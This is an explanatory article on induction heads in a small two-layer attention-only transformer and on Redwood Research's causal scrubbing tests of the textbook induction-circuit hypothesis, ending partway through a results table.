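# Causal scrubbing tests of the induction head hypothesis in small attention-only models

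## The induction circuit and the small model used to test it

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that continue repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability that the model gives to B when A appears again. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in 2021, in very small models, and explained the behaviour in terms of two attention heads in successive layers, the first preparing information that the second uses. This explanation became a standard example of a circuit, a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, still puts it first among its examples.

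Causal scrubbing tests accounts of this kind by replacing every internal value that an account treats as irrelevant with the corresponding value from an unrelated text, and measuring how much of the model's performance survives. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published the procedure in 2022 and tried it on the induction heads of a two-layer model. For the two-head account, 35% of the induction heads' contribution to performance survived.

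### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The log loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. The loss is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The model's loss on a body of text is the average over positions, and lower is better. A component that only moves probability among wrong tokens has no effect on the loss, because the loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token.

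Suppose a passage mentions Mr. Dursley and, a few sentences later, reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model's tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". A model that used only the last token, "urs", would have to divide its probability among all the tokens that tend to follow "urs" in ordinary text. The earlier mention makes "ley" much more likely, and small transformers use induction heads to take advantage of that information.

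### What an attention head does

The model keeps a vector called the residual stream at every position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token. Each attention head then adds its output to the stream, and at the end a matrix called the unembedding converts the total into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper that introduced induction heads, describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can read what earlier layers have written to it.

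Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions. A head takes three readings from the residual stream $x$, each through its own learned matrix:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \quad k_j = W_K x_j, \quad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The query $q_i$ encodes what the head should match at the current position $i$, the key $k_j$ encodes the information at position $j$ that the query is compared with, and the value $v_j$ is the content the head would copy from $j$. The head computes the dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$ for the current position and every earlier one, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$. When $A_{ij}$ is large, the head "attends" from $i$ to $j$. The head adds its output, $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, to the residual stream at position $i$.

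A head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and its values determine what information it moves from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, which matters for testing because an experimenter can change a head's query input without changing its keys or values.

### The circuit on "Dursley"

Three positions in the Dursley passage matter: the first "urs", the first "ley" right after it, and the second "urs", where the model has to predict what comes next.

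At the first "ley", a first-layer head called the previous-token head attends one position back, to "urs", and adds a vector to the residual stream that encodes "the previous token is urs". It does the same at every position in any text, so the residual stream at each position encodes both the current token and the one before it.

At the second "urs", the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the embedding of "urs". Its key at the first "ley" comes from the previous-token head's output there, which carries information about the preceding "urs". The query and key match, so the induction head attends to "ley". Its value comes from the embedding of "ley" itself, and its output raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

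This works because the keys are shifted by one place. The head compares "urs" with each token's predecessor, so it attends to the token that followed the earlier "urs". If it compared "urs" with the tokens themselves, it would attend to the earlier "urs", which doesn't help predict the continuation.

In this arrangement, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition, a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines two other kinds of composition by the matrix that receives the earlier output. In Q-composition, the output passes through the later head's query matrix and changes what that head attends to, while in V-composition it passes through the value matrix and changes the content the head moves.

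The K-composition can be written out. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$, and suppose the previous-token head attends entirely to the position before. Then its contribution to the key at $j$ depends only on $e_{j-1}$, and the induction head's score for attending from $i$ to $j$ contains the term

$$e_i^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, W_O^{prev} W_V^{prev} \, e_{j-1}$$

The product of the four matrices compares the current token with the token before $j$. If this product gives high scores to identical tokens, the head does induction, even for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

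Redwood tested the textbook hypothesis that comes from this picture. Under this hypothesis, the induction heads take their queries and values only from token embeddings, and their keys only from the previous-token head.

### Why it takes two layers

In a one-layer model, the key at "ley" can depend only on "ley" and its position, because no earlier layer has copied information about the preceding tokens there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise explains that in the sequence A B … A, B and the second A start out with no shared information, so a first layer has to supply some.

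According to Elhage and colleagues, a single layer can learn a table of "skip-trigrams", rules such as "if *ley* appeared somewhere earlier and the current token is *urs*, make *ley* more likely". These rules depend on training statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which, but they can come close to induction in special cases. Their one-layer models did this with words like "Ralph", which is one token after a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", otherwise. When the current token is "R", a head attends back to the whole-word token and makes "alph" more likely. The model learns this rule for particular tokens, so it would not carry over to a new name.

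Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on sequences of length $n$ only if the product $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. Here $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ is the embedding dimension, and $p$ is the number of bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension, and precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$.

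Their proof uses a standard communication puzzle. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has the position of one of them. Alice may send Bob one message, after which Bob must name that bit. No scheme with messages shorter than $k$ bits always succeeds. To turn this into an induction task, the input lists Alice's bits in order, with a question mark before the bit Bob wants and a zero before each of the others, and ends with another question mark. A model that does induction will output Bob's bit at that last position. In a single layer, each head's output there is a weighted average to which Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separate sums. Alice can send her sums, which take roughly $hmp$ bits, and Bob can finish the calculation, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. A single layer has trouble with this task because the token before each bit determines whether that bit matters,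 and the layer never combines neighbouring tokens before summing over the whole sequence.

This shows that some composition between layers is necessary unless the model has an enormous single layer, but it doesn't show which composition a trained model uses. Elhage and colleagues were more careful on this point than many retellings of their paper. They presented K-composition with a previous-token head as the "minimal way" to create an induction head, and added that real ones can be more complicated. Some of their other two-layer models had a head that attended further back than one token, presumably so that induction heads could match longer prefixes.

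They later had to extend the caveat to their main example. The paper had reported that only one first-layer head in this model composed with the induction heads, based on a diagram of how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head. A bug in a matrix library had filtered out most kinds of composition other than the expected one. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. So there was already reason to doubt that the minimal mechanism was complete in this model.

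### Two definitions of an induction head

The term "induction head" has two meanings. The 2021 paper ties it to the mechanism just described. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that this usage was a bit vague, because the team had found several behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together and had named the heads that showed them. The 2022 paper instead defines induction heads by their behaviour, because the team wanted to study them in large models, where tracing mechanisms through the weights is much harder.

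The test is to run the model on a sequence of random tokens that then repeats. A head counts as an induction head if it shows two properties:

- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that induction would predict next, the one that followed the current token last time.
- **Copying:** its output increases the logit of the token it attends to.

Testing on random tokens distinguishes induction heads from heads that simply attend to any earlier word likely to fit the current position. As Olsson and colleagues point out, such a head would often attend to the right word in ordinary text, but random sequences lack the cues it relies on. In practice, heads show both properties to varying degrees, with a clear group far above chance.

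A head can pass this test whatever its mechanism. One that matches two or three tokens instead of one, or takes its queries from several earlier heads, could show much the same attention pattern on random repeats. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, an essay that draws on six months of research at Redwood, argues that readers often confuse the behavioural definition with the mechanistic one and credit heads in large models with a mechanism that nobody has shown them to have. Redwood's experiments keep the definitions separate by using behaviour to identify the heads and treating the mechanism as the hypothesis to test.

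### Redwood's two-layer model

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), a later Redwood paper on the same network, describes a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each. It has no MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers that process each position separately in ordinary transformers. The residual stream has 256 dimensions, each head works in 32, and the sixteen heads together have about half a million weights. The model was trained on OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and the experiments use held-out passages from the same collection, cut to 300 tokens. The model is public, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives its name in a standard software library as "redwood_attn_2l".

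A layer norm before each attention layer recentres the residual stream vector and rescales it to a standard size. The size of one head's contribution, as a later head reads it, therefore depends on everything else in the stream at that position, which makes it slightly inaccurate to treat the stream as a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues treat the effect as a variable scaling factor and otherwise ignore it.

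The model uses "shortformer" positional encodings, a less common method that adds position vectors only when computing queries and keys. Heads can use position to decide where to attend, as a previous-token head must, but the values contain no position information, so none enters the residual stream. Many other transformers add a position vector to each token embedding, which puts position information in the residual stream, where any head can copy it.

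That rules out another way of doing induction. If the stream carried positions, a first-layer head at the second "urs" could find the first "urs" and copy its position, and a second-layer head could then attend to that position plus one. Elhage and colleagues call an algorithm of this sort pointer arithmetic, and note that it is available only when the stream carries positions. Their own models used a positional scheme similar to Redwood's, so the Redwood model is a fair one for testing their account, though it was trained separately and could have learned a different solution.

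### Finding the heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Redwood label heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so 0.0 is the first head of the first layer and 1.5 is the sixth head of the second. They found the relevant heads by looking at plots of each head's attention weights for the string "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Each plot is a square grid with a row for each token the head attends from and a column for each token it attends to.

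A previous-token head should produce an unbroken line just below the main diagonal, because every token attends to the one before it. Head 0.0 mostly fits this pattern, but it sometimes attends to the current token, for instance at "to", and sometimes puts substantial weight on the marker that opens the text.

An induction head's attention pattern should show short diagonal streaks off the main diagonal, where the rows cover one occurrence of "Dursley" and the columns cover another. The head should attend from the second and third "D" to the first "urs", and from the second and third "urs" to the first "ley". Heads 1.5 and 1.6 show these streaks clearly. When the current token has not appeared before, these heads often attend to the first token of the sequence.

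This evidence is weaker than the behavioural definition requires. The grids come from natural text, where repetition is not the only cue, and they show where a head attends but not how its output affects the prediction. They also don't show where the queries and keys came from, which could differ from the textbook account in many ways. At each position, heads 1.5 and 1.6 read a stream that is the sum of nine parts: the token embedding and the outputs of eight first-layer heads. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so if we ignore position vectors and layer norm, it splits into 9 × 9 = 81 products. Under the textbook hypothesis, only the product of the embedding on the query side and head 0.0 on the key side matters, so the other eighty should make no difference to the loss.

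## How causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis into a score

If 80 of the 81 products make no difference, an experimenter should be able to corrupt all 80 without changing the loss. Corrupting them one at a time would be a weaker test, because two first-layer heads might carry the same information to the induction heads, and the loss would then rise only if both were corrupted. Causal scrubbing therefore uses a single run of the model to make every replacement the hypothesis permits. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, the 2022 Redwood Research post that introduced the method, later considered whether something simpler would have been enough. He thought not, because he saw no other way to get one number for a whole explanation.

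### Two graphs and a map

The behaviour under test has to be an average. Let $f(x)$ be some quantity measured on an input $x$, and let $D$ be a dataset. The thing to explain is then $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$. For a language model, $x$ is a text together with the token that actually came next, and $f$ runs the model and computes the log loss. Redwood Research defines a hypothesis about this average as three objects:

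- **$G$**, a computational graph of the model. Each node is a calculation, and the arrows show which results feed into which calculations. The loss is the last node.
- **$I$**, the interpretation, usually a smaller graph. Its nodes compute things a person can state, such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
- **$c$**, a map that pairs each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow, $G$ must have one between the corresponding nodes.

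Any node or arrow of $G$ that the map leaves out is, under the hypothesis, irrelevant to the behaviour.

The map only pairs up nodes and doesn't specify which activation stands for "yes, greater than 3", which researchers seldom know. So the method tests a weaker consequence of the pairing: if two inputs give the same value at a node of $I$, the activations they produce at the matching node of $G$ should be interchangeable. Redwood considers this enough for a meaningful test, but acknowledges that it won't catch every wrong hypothesis.

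### Two kinds of replacement

The post's example is a small network that reads three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and predicts a true-or-false label. Nodes $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ read the numbers, $n_4$ combines their results, and a last node compares $n_4$ with the label to get the loss. Under the hypothesis, $n_1$ checks whether $z_1 > 3$, $n_2$ checks whether $z_2 > 3$, and $n_4$ is true if either check succeeds, while $n_3$ and $z_3$ don't matter.

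The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both have the label "true". The first number exceeds 3 in both, so they are equivalent at $n_1$. While running the network on (5, 6, 7), an experimenter may therefore replace $n_1$'s activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4). The same swap is not allowed at $n_2$, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. It is allowed at $n_4$, because "either number exceeds 3" is true of both inputs.

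Irrelevant inputs need no such match. If $n_1$ depends only on the first number, the experimenter can feed it second and third numbers from any input. Likewise, $n_2$ can receive arbitrary first and third numbers, and $n_3$ can run on an unrelated input. The hypothesis allows all these replacements at once.

### The recursive algorithm

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as it can, starting at the output and working back towards the input:

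1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and begin at the output node.
2. Look at the nodes that feed the current node. For each one that is important under the hypothesis, draw a new input that agrees with the current reference on the matching value in $I$. Compute that node's activation by repeating the procedure there, with the new input as its reference.
3. For the feeding nodes that are irrelevant under the hypothesis, draw one random input and use their ordinary activations on it.
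4. Run the current node on the activations from steps 2 and 3.
5. Do all this for many reference inputs and average $f$. In the induction experiments, the result is the scrubbed model's average loss.

In one possible run on the small network, the reference is (5, 6, 7) with the label "true", and the loss node keeps that label. For $n_4$, the algorithm randomly draws an input on which at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3. It gets (8, 0, 4), which becomes the reference for everything that feeds $n_4$. For $n_1$, it then draws an input whose first number is above 3, and gets (9, 1, 2). For $n_2$, it draws an input whose second number is not above 3, because the second number in the new reference is 0, and gets (7, 2, 6). Node $n_3$ runs on a random input. Finally, $n_1$ receives 9 as its first number and $n_2$ receives 2 as its second, each with random numbers in the other two places.

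If the hypothesis is right, $n_1$ is true, $n_2$ is false and $n_4$ is true, so the loss should stay close to the original even though the numbers 5, 6 and 7 are no longer used in the calculation. Suppose instead that $n_1$ also requires the third number to be large. Its third number is random, so $n_1$ will sometimes be false when it should be true. Because $n_2$ is also false, $n_4$ will then be wrong, and the average loss will rise.

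This only works if different parts of the network can receive different inputs. In the ordinary graph, one copy of $z_1$ feeds both $n_1$ and $n_2$, so it can't be kept for one and randomised for the other. Redwood solves this by treating the network as a tree in which every path from input to output starts with its own copy of the input. Swapping an activation then means swapping all the input copies upstream of it. The algorithm walks through the tree one path at a time without ever building it.

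Testing the induction circuit also requires these copies. Under the textbook hypothesis, head 0.0 matters for the keys of the induction heads but not for their queries or values. Replacing the output of 0.0 everywhere would corrupt the keys as well. With separate copies, the keys can use the output of 0.0 on the real text while the queries and values use its output on another text.

Step 3 takes all the irrelevant inputs to one node from the same random input, but uses different random inputs for different nodes. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix (2022) discusses alternatives to this choice. Sampling every irrelevant node separately would make the result depend on how the graph is drawn. For example, an attention layer would get one random input if drawn as one node, but eight if drawn as eight heads. Separate sampling would also destroy correlations that the model may need to function at all.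 Using one random input for the whole network is a legitimate experiment, but it tests a less specific hypothesis because it permits fewer swaps.

The appendix proves that if the reference is a uniformly random member of the dataset, so is each input the algorithm draws, taken alone. Sort the dataset $D$ into classes $D_k$ by the value at some node of $I$. The reference falls in class $k$ with probability $|D_k|/|D|$, and the algorithm then picks each member of that class with probability $1/|D_k|$. The product is $1/|D|$, so the new input is also uniformly random, and the same argument applies at the next step back. Scrubbing changes only how the inputs on different paths relate to one another. A second proof shows that it makes those relations as random as possible (the distribution with maximum entropy) while each node of $I$ still receives its usual combinations of values.

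That guarantee covers the nodes of the interpretation, but nodes in the actual network can still receive combinations of inputs that no single text would produce, such as a query from one passage and part of a key from another. A low score could therefore be partly due to the mixing itself.

### Rewriting the model

A network's code seldom divides the calculation the way a hypothesis does. For instance, the induction heads read a single residual stream, while the textbook hypothesis distinguishes what the embedding put there from what head 0.0 put there. Redwood therefore allows any rewrite of the model that gives the same output as the original on every input. An experimenter can write the residual stream as a sum with one term per head, duplicate a head's output so that the keys and queries read separate copies, or split an activation into the part that lies in a chosen subspace and the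 remainder. These rewrites can change the model's output only once someone feeds the parts different inputs.

A further rewrite makes it possible to test approximate claims. Let $a(x)$ be a component's actual output on input $x$, and let $b(x)$ be what a researcher thinks that output amounts to. Since

$$a(x) = b(x) + \big(a(x) - b(x)\big),$$

the model can compute both terms and add them without any change in its behaviour. If $b$ captures everything relevant, the error term is irrelevant, so the experimenter takes it from another input $x'$:

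$$a_{\text{scrubbed}} = b(x) + \big(a(x') - b(x')\big).$$

When $b$ describes the component perfectly, the error is zero everywhere and the scrubbed output equals $a(x)$. When $b$ is a constant, it describes nothing, and the constants cancel to leave $a(x')$, the component's output on an unrelated input. Real descriptions fall between these two cases, and the loss measures how much their errors matter.

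*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the whole project by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, used this method on Redwood's other test case, a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses balances. One of its heads seemed to compute the proportion $p$ of open parentheses and write it along a single direction in the residual stream. The researchers rewrote the head's output as a function of $p$ plus an error, took the error from random strings, and got practically the same loss as before the rewrite. This is decent evidence about how the head encodes $p$, but it adds little evidence that $p$ was the right quantity, because the version before the rewrite already depended on that assumption.

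Causal scrubbing allows any rewrite of the model that gives the same outputs, even a lookup table, which contains none of the model's mechanism. If a model's loss is zero on every input, the constant function zero is a valid rewrite of the loss computation. Chan and colleagues call free rewriting "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". According to the final appendix, the method only checks whether an interpretation is faithful, so people have to judge whether it is mechanistic. This is tolerable in the induction study because its rewrites mostly split sums that the architecture computes, and a reader can inspect each one.

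### Why resample instead of deleting

Researchers who want to show that a component doesn't matter have often set its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Redwood argues that both test the wrong claim. The more sensible claim is that the component's activations carry no information about *this* input that helps with the task. The model may still need those activations to look normal, and replacing them with enormous numbers would break almost any model. Resampling fits the claim closely, because an activation from another input has all the usual properties except its connection to the right answer.

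Zero and mean ablation may set a component to a value it never produces. If its activations lie on a ring, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no activation falls, and training has not constrained how the rest of the network behaves there. Ablation can then either raise or lower measured performance. The appendix describes a hypothetical model that predicts a number and happens to give larger answers when some irrelevant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation worsens performance on data where the model already guesses too high, which makes the component look useful, but improves performance on data where the model guesses too low.

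Zero and mean ablation also remove variation. The appendix illustrates this with a model that has three modules, M1, M2 and M3. The model was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Normally the model computes its answer from M1 and M2. When dropout switches off M2, the model uses M3 instead and performs almost as well.

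Suppose that M2's average output is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both set it to zero. This has the same effect as dropout, so M3 takes over, performance barely changes, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that M2 was irrelevant. Resampling instead replaces M2's output with its output on another input. That output looks normal, so it doesn't trigger the fallback. The model uses the misleading value, and performance drops significantly. The authors admit that the example is somewhat unrealistic, but the same mistake is possible in any network with backup components.

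Resampling is closely related to a technique from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) places many interpretability methods within that theory, including causal scrubbing. Its basic tool is the interchange intervention, which fixes some internal variables at the values they would take on a different input. Researchers make matching interventions on the network and the algorithm, and count how often the two give the same output. In the small network, for example, they could run (5, 0, 4), where the first number exceeds 3 and the second does not, and give $n_1$ the activation it has on (1, 0, 4). The algorithm now outputs "false", and the network should too. Causal scrubbing never makes that swap, because the algorithm's value for $n_1$ differs between the two inputs. Geiger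 and colleagues note that it uses the interpretation only to choose inputs and never intervenes on the interpretation itself. They therefore class it as an ablation method. It tests whether behaviour survives swaps that the hypothesis says are harmless, but not whether behaviour changes as predicted after other swaps.

### From losses to a percentage

A scrubbed loss means little by itself, so Redwood places it on a scale between two other losses:

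$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged, and 0% if scrubbing raises it to the ablated baseline's loss. A scrubbed model with a lower loss than the original scores above 100%, and one with a higher loss than the baseline scores below 0%.

The score depends heavily on the baseline, and Redwood's two studies use different ones. The baseline in the appendix comes from shuffling the labels, so the model's answer on one input is compared with the correct answer for another. This represents total ignorance about why the model gives its answers. It is also very generous to the hypothesis, because a model that is confident and wrong has a far higher loss than one that merely guesses.

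The parenthesis model shows how much the shuffled-label baseline can raise a score. The model's normal loss is 0.0003. In the experiment with the head that computes $p$, Chan and colleagues report a scrubbed loss of 0.56 and a score of about 88%. These figures imply a loss of about 4.7 with shuffled labels. A model that answered "50% likely" to every string would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. With that as the baseline, the score would be about 19%.

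The induction study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), uses a narrower baseline. Only the two induction heads receive an unrelated text, while the rest of the model receives the real one. This raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and a hypothesis's score is the percentage of that 0.053 increase it recovers. The textbook hypothesis's score of 35% therefore corresponds to a scrubbed loss of about 0.194.

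If the study had shuffled labels instead, and this had produced a loss of 1.0 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the textbook hypothesis would have scored 96%. That score would mean little, because the model with its induction heads fully ablated would have scored 94%. The narrower baseline suits a question about induction heads because it gives no credit for what the rest of the model does. It also means that the scores of 35% for induction and 88% for parentheses don't show that Redwood understood the parenthesis model better.

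Even with a shared baseline, two scores are comparable only if the hypotheses are about equally specific. A hypothesis under which everything that every node encodes matters permits no replacements, so it scores 100%. On the parenthesis model, Redwood scored 88% with a detailed account of what two of the heads take as input and 84% with a detailed account of a third head's input. Combining the two accounts lowered the score to 72%. The combined hypothesis permits so many replacements that a single run can combine as many as 51 different inputs.

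The formula also compares averages, so a token that scrubbing makes easier to predict can offset one that it makes harder. The appendix defends this choice by arguing that matching the model's behaviour on each input would require explaining its noise. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need its outputs explained. The argument is reasonable for noise, but averaging also lets real errors cancel, and Redwood used a stricter score in later work on the same model.

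### What the induction experiments simplify

The full algorithm draws new inputs at every step, but the induction study takes every replacement for a test example from a single partner text. Each example keeps the same partner across experiments, so a difference between two scores depends more on the hypotheses than on which texts were sampled. However, the replacements remain correlated. When a hypothesis makes parts of both the queries and the values irrelevant, the replacements for those parts come from the same partner text, whereas the full algorithm could take them from two. By the reasoning in the appendix, this makes each hypothesis in the study somewhat less specific than it would be under the full algorithm.

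The interpretation graphs are simple too. Each one is the model's own graph with some arrows missing, and every node passes on its complete value. For example, to test the claim that the values come only from embeddings, the researchers delete the arrow from the first layer to the value input of the induction heads. Since nodes pass on their complete values, two texts are equivalent at a node only if they produce exactly the same value there. The study runs the important paths on the real text instead of looking for other texts that match.

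Only the last refinement uses equivalent values. It sorts positions into "typical" and "atypical" ones for the previous-token head and swaps attention patterns within each group. Every earlier experiment amounts to running the model on two texts at once, with the important paths receiving the real text and all the others receiving its paired text. This is a case of the simpler procedure that Redwood later called path patching. Chan and colleagues note of the test on values that this kind of hypothesis specifies which paths matter but not what the model computes along them.

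## The first test: the textbook hypothesis recovers 35%

The textbook hypothesis makes three claims about heads 1.5 and 1.6: their values come from token embeddings, their queries do too, and their keys come from the previous-token head. In 2022 Redwood tested each claim separately and then all three together, always on the same set of prediction examples. How the researchers chose those examples affects what every score means.

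### Choosing the examples

At most positions in a text, induction helps little in predicting the next token. For example, knowing which word followed the last "the" rarely helps predict what follows the next one. Chan and colleagues therefore split held-out OpenWebText passages into examples, each with a context and the token that came next, and kept only those whose context ended in a token from a fixed list. The list contains tokens after which a simple induction rule predicts better, on average, than bigram statistics.

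Bigram statistics record how often one token directly follows another across the whole corpus. They give a probability $P$ that B follows A, whatever the rest of the text contains. The induction rule starts from $P$ and looks at the earlier occurrences of A in the same text. If B followed $m$ of them and some other token followed the remaining $n$, the rule adds $\beta m$ to the log probability of B and $\beta n$ to the log probability of "anything but B". A softmax over these two numbers gives the new probability:

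$$P_\beta(B \mid A) = \frac{P e^{\beta m}}{P e^{\beta m} + (1-P)\, e^{\beta n}}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much each earlier occurrence counts. Put another way, the rule multiplies the odds of B, $P/(1-P)$, by $e^{\beta(m-n)}$.

Suppose, with invented figures, that $\beta$ is 1 and that "ley" follows "urs" 2% of the time in the corpus. At the first "urs" in a text, $m$ and $n$ are both zero, so both methods give "ley" a loss of 3.91. If the text keeps repeating "Dursley", the induction rule's loss falls to 2.95 at the second "urs" and 2.03 at the third. But if an equally rare token follows the third "urs" instead, the rule's loss there is 5.89. The rule does much worse after a word like "the". If "the" has already appeared ten times with ten different continuations, the rule adds about 10 to the loss on a rare new one.

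For each token A, the researchers averaged both losses over the places where A occurs, and put A on the list if the induction rule's average loss was lower by more than a small threshold. They don't give values for $\beta$ or the threshold, and they guess that other ways of choosing the list would give similar results.

This procedure selects tokens without checking whether induction works in a particular example. If "urs" is on the list, the test includes the first "urs" in a text, where the heads have no earlier continuation to copy, and any later "urs" that continues in a new way. The loss always depends on the actual next token, even when induction would predict a different one. Redwood Research chose this design because it wanted to understand what determines when the model uses induction, as well as how the model carries it out, so a good account of the heads has to cover the cases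 where copying would be a mistake.

Restricting the examples also weakens the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues point out that it amounts to making no claim about what happens after tokens that aren't on the list. Redwood got lower scores when it measured the loss on all tokens, so the 35% comes from conditions that favour the textbook account.

### The effect of the two heads

On these examples, the original model's loss is 0.160. Resampling the two induction heads raises it to 0.213, and each hypothesis has to recover this gap of 0.053.

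Both losses are oddly low for next-token prediction. If they were ordinary per-token averages, the original model would typically give the right token a probability of $e^{-0.160}$, or 85%. That is far more than one would expect a two-layer network without MLPs to achieve on web pages, even after tokens that favour induction.

A later result on the same model makes the ordinary reading even harder to believe. In 2023 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also resampled both induction heads, but they measured the effect on all tokens and found that the loss on a token changed by 0.702 on average, counting rises and falls alike. Loss can't be negative, so the change on any token is at most the sum of its losses before and after. If the losses before and after averaged 0.160 and 0.213, the average change could be at most 0.373. The heads would then matter at most about half as much after tokens chosen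 for induction as after tokens in general, which makes little sense.

One possible explanation is that the researchers divided the total loss at the selected positions by the number of all positions. If 5% of positions were selected, a reported 0.160 would mean 3.2 per selected token, and the gap would be about 1.1. Chan and colleagues don't say how they averaged, so this is a guess. The percentages would be the same either way, because multiplying every loss by the same factor doesn't change a ratio of differences. But comparing 0.160 or 0.053 with per-token losses from other work would be a mistake.

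### Values from embeddings only: 90%

Each single test corrupts one of the induction heads' three inputs and computes the other two from the real text. To corrupt the values, the researchers kept the token embeddings from the real text but took the output of the whole first layer from the example's partner text.

In the Dursley passage, the induction heads still attend from the second "urs" to the first "ley" as before, because their queries and keys haven't changed. But they now copy a mixture of the embedding of "ley" and the outputs of the eight first-layer heads at the same position in the partner text. If the values depend only on embeddings, the outputs from the partner text are harmless.

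This recovered 90% of the gap, so the embedding supplies most of the useful information that the heads copy. Chan and colleagues still call the claim "somewhat wrong", because the first layer's output accounts for the remaining 10%.

### Queries from embeddings only: 51%

The query test makes the same replacement in the query instead. At the second "urs", the query combines the real embedding of "urs" with the first layer's output from the partner text. The position vectors stay the same because each position has the same vector in every text. The keys and values are entirely real, so the correct target is still available to the heads.

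Only 51% of the gap was recovered, so the first layer must contribute a good deal to the induction heads' queries, although in the textbook account it contributes nothing to them.

Resampling can make such a contribution look larger than deletion would. In the scrubbed query, head 0.0's information about the previous token describes a word from the partner text, so the induction heads may look for an "urs" that came after the wrong token. Some of the lost 49% could come from this misdirection and the rest from losing the correct information, but the score doesn't separate the two.

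Small errors in a query can also have large effects, because the softmax exponentiates the attention scores. Suppose the score for "ley" is 6 points above the score of each of the 100 other positions. "Ley" then gets 80% of the attention. If a corrupted query reduces this lead to 4 points, its share falls to 35%, even though "ley" still has the highest score.

### Keys from the previous token only: 79%

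The claim about keys is that the induction heads' keys depend only on head 0.0 and that head 0.0 works as a previous-token head. Keeping the full output of head 0.0 and corrupting everything else would test only the first part, because it would not show what the head does.

Chan and colleagues tested both parts together by splitting up the output of head 0.0. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so they could treat the weights and the contents separately. They applied the head's value and output matrices to both texts and combined the results using two masks, which are grids of ones and zeros the same shape as the attention pattern. The first mask has ones only on the diagonal directly below the main one, where each position attends to the one before it, and lets through content from the real text. The second has ones everywhere else the head can attend and lets through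 content from the partner text.

They also took the attention weights themselves from the partner text. If $A'$ stands for those weights, $x$ for the head's inputs on the real text and $x'$ for its inputs on the partner text, the scrubbed output of head 0.0 at position $j$ is

$$h_j = A'_{j,\,j-1}\, W_O W_V\, x_{j-1} \;+ \sum_{k \le j,\; k \ne j-1} A'_{jk}\, W_O W_V\, x'_k$$

A perfect previous-token head would have $A'_{j,\,j-1} = 1$ in every text, so the sum on the right would vanish and the output would be exactly what the head produces on the real text. But head 0.0's attention varies between texts. If it puts 90% of its attention on the previous token at the relevant position in the partner text, the key at "ley" gets 90% of the signal for "urs" and some unrelated content. If the partner text has "to" at that position, head 0.0 sometimes attends to the current token instead, and much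 of the signal for "urs" is then lost.

The test therefore lowers the score whenever head 0.0 departs from its supposed role in a way that affects the induction heads. The test also takes the rest of the key's input from the partner text, including the embedding of "ley" and the output of the other seven first-layer heads.

The keys still recovered 79%, well above the score for the queries, even though the key claim is the most specific of the three and permits the most replacements. The textbook account of K-composition is closer to correct about the keys, which involve the previous-token head. It is less accurate about the queries, which looked simpler and were supposed to need only the current token's embedding.

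### All three together: 35%

The last experiment makes all these replacements in a single run. The table shows the four scores and the loss each implies on the study's scale.

| Test | What the induction heads still get from the real text | Loss recovered | Implied loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | Embeddings for the values; full queries and keys | 90% | 0.165 |
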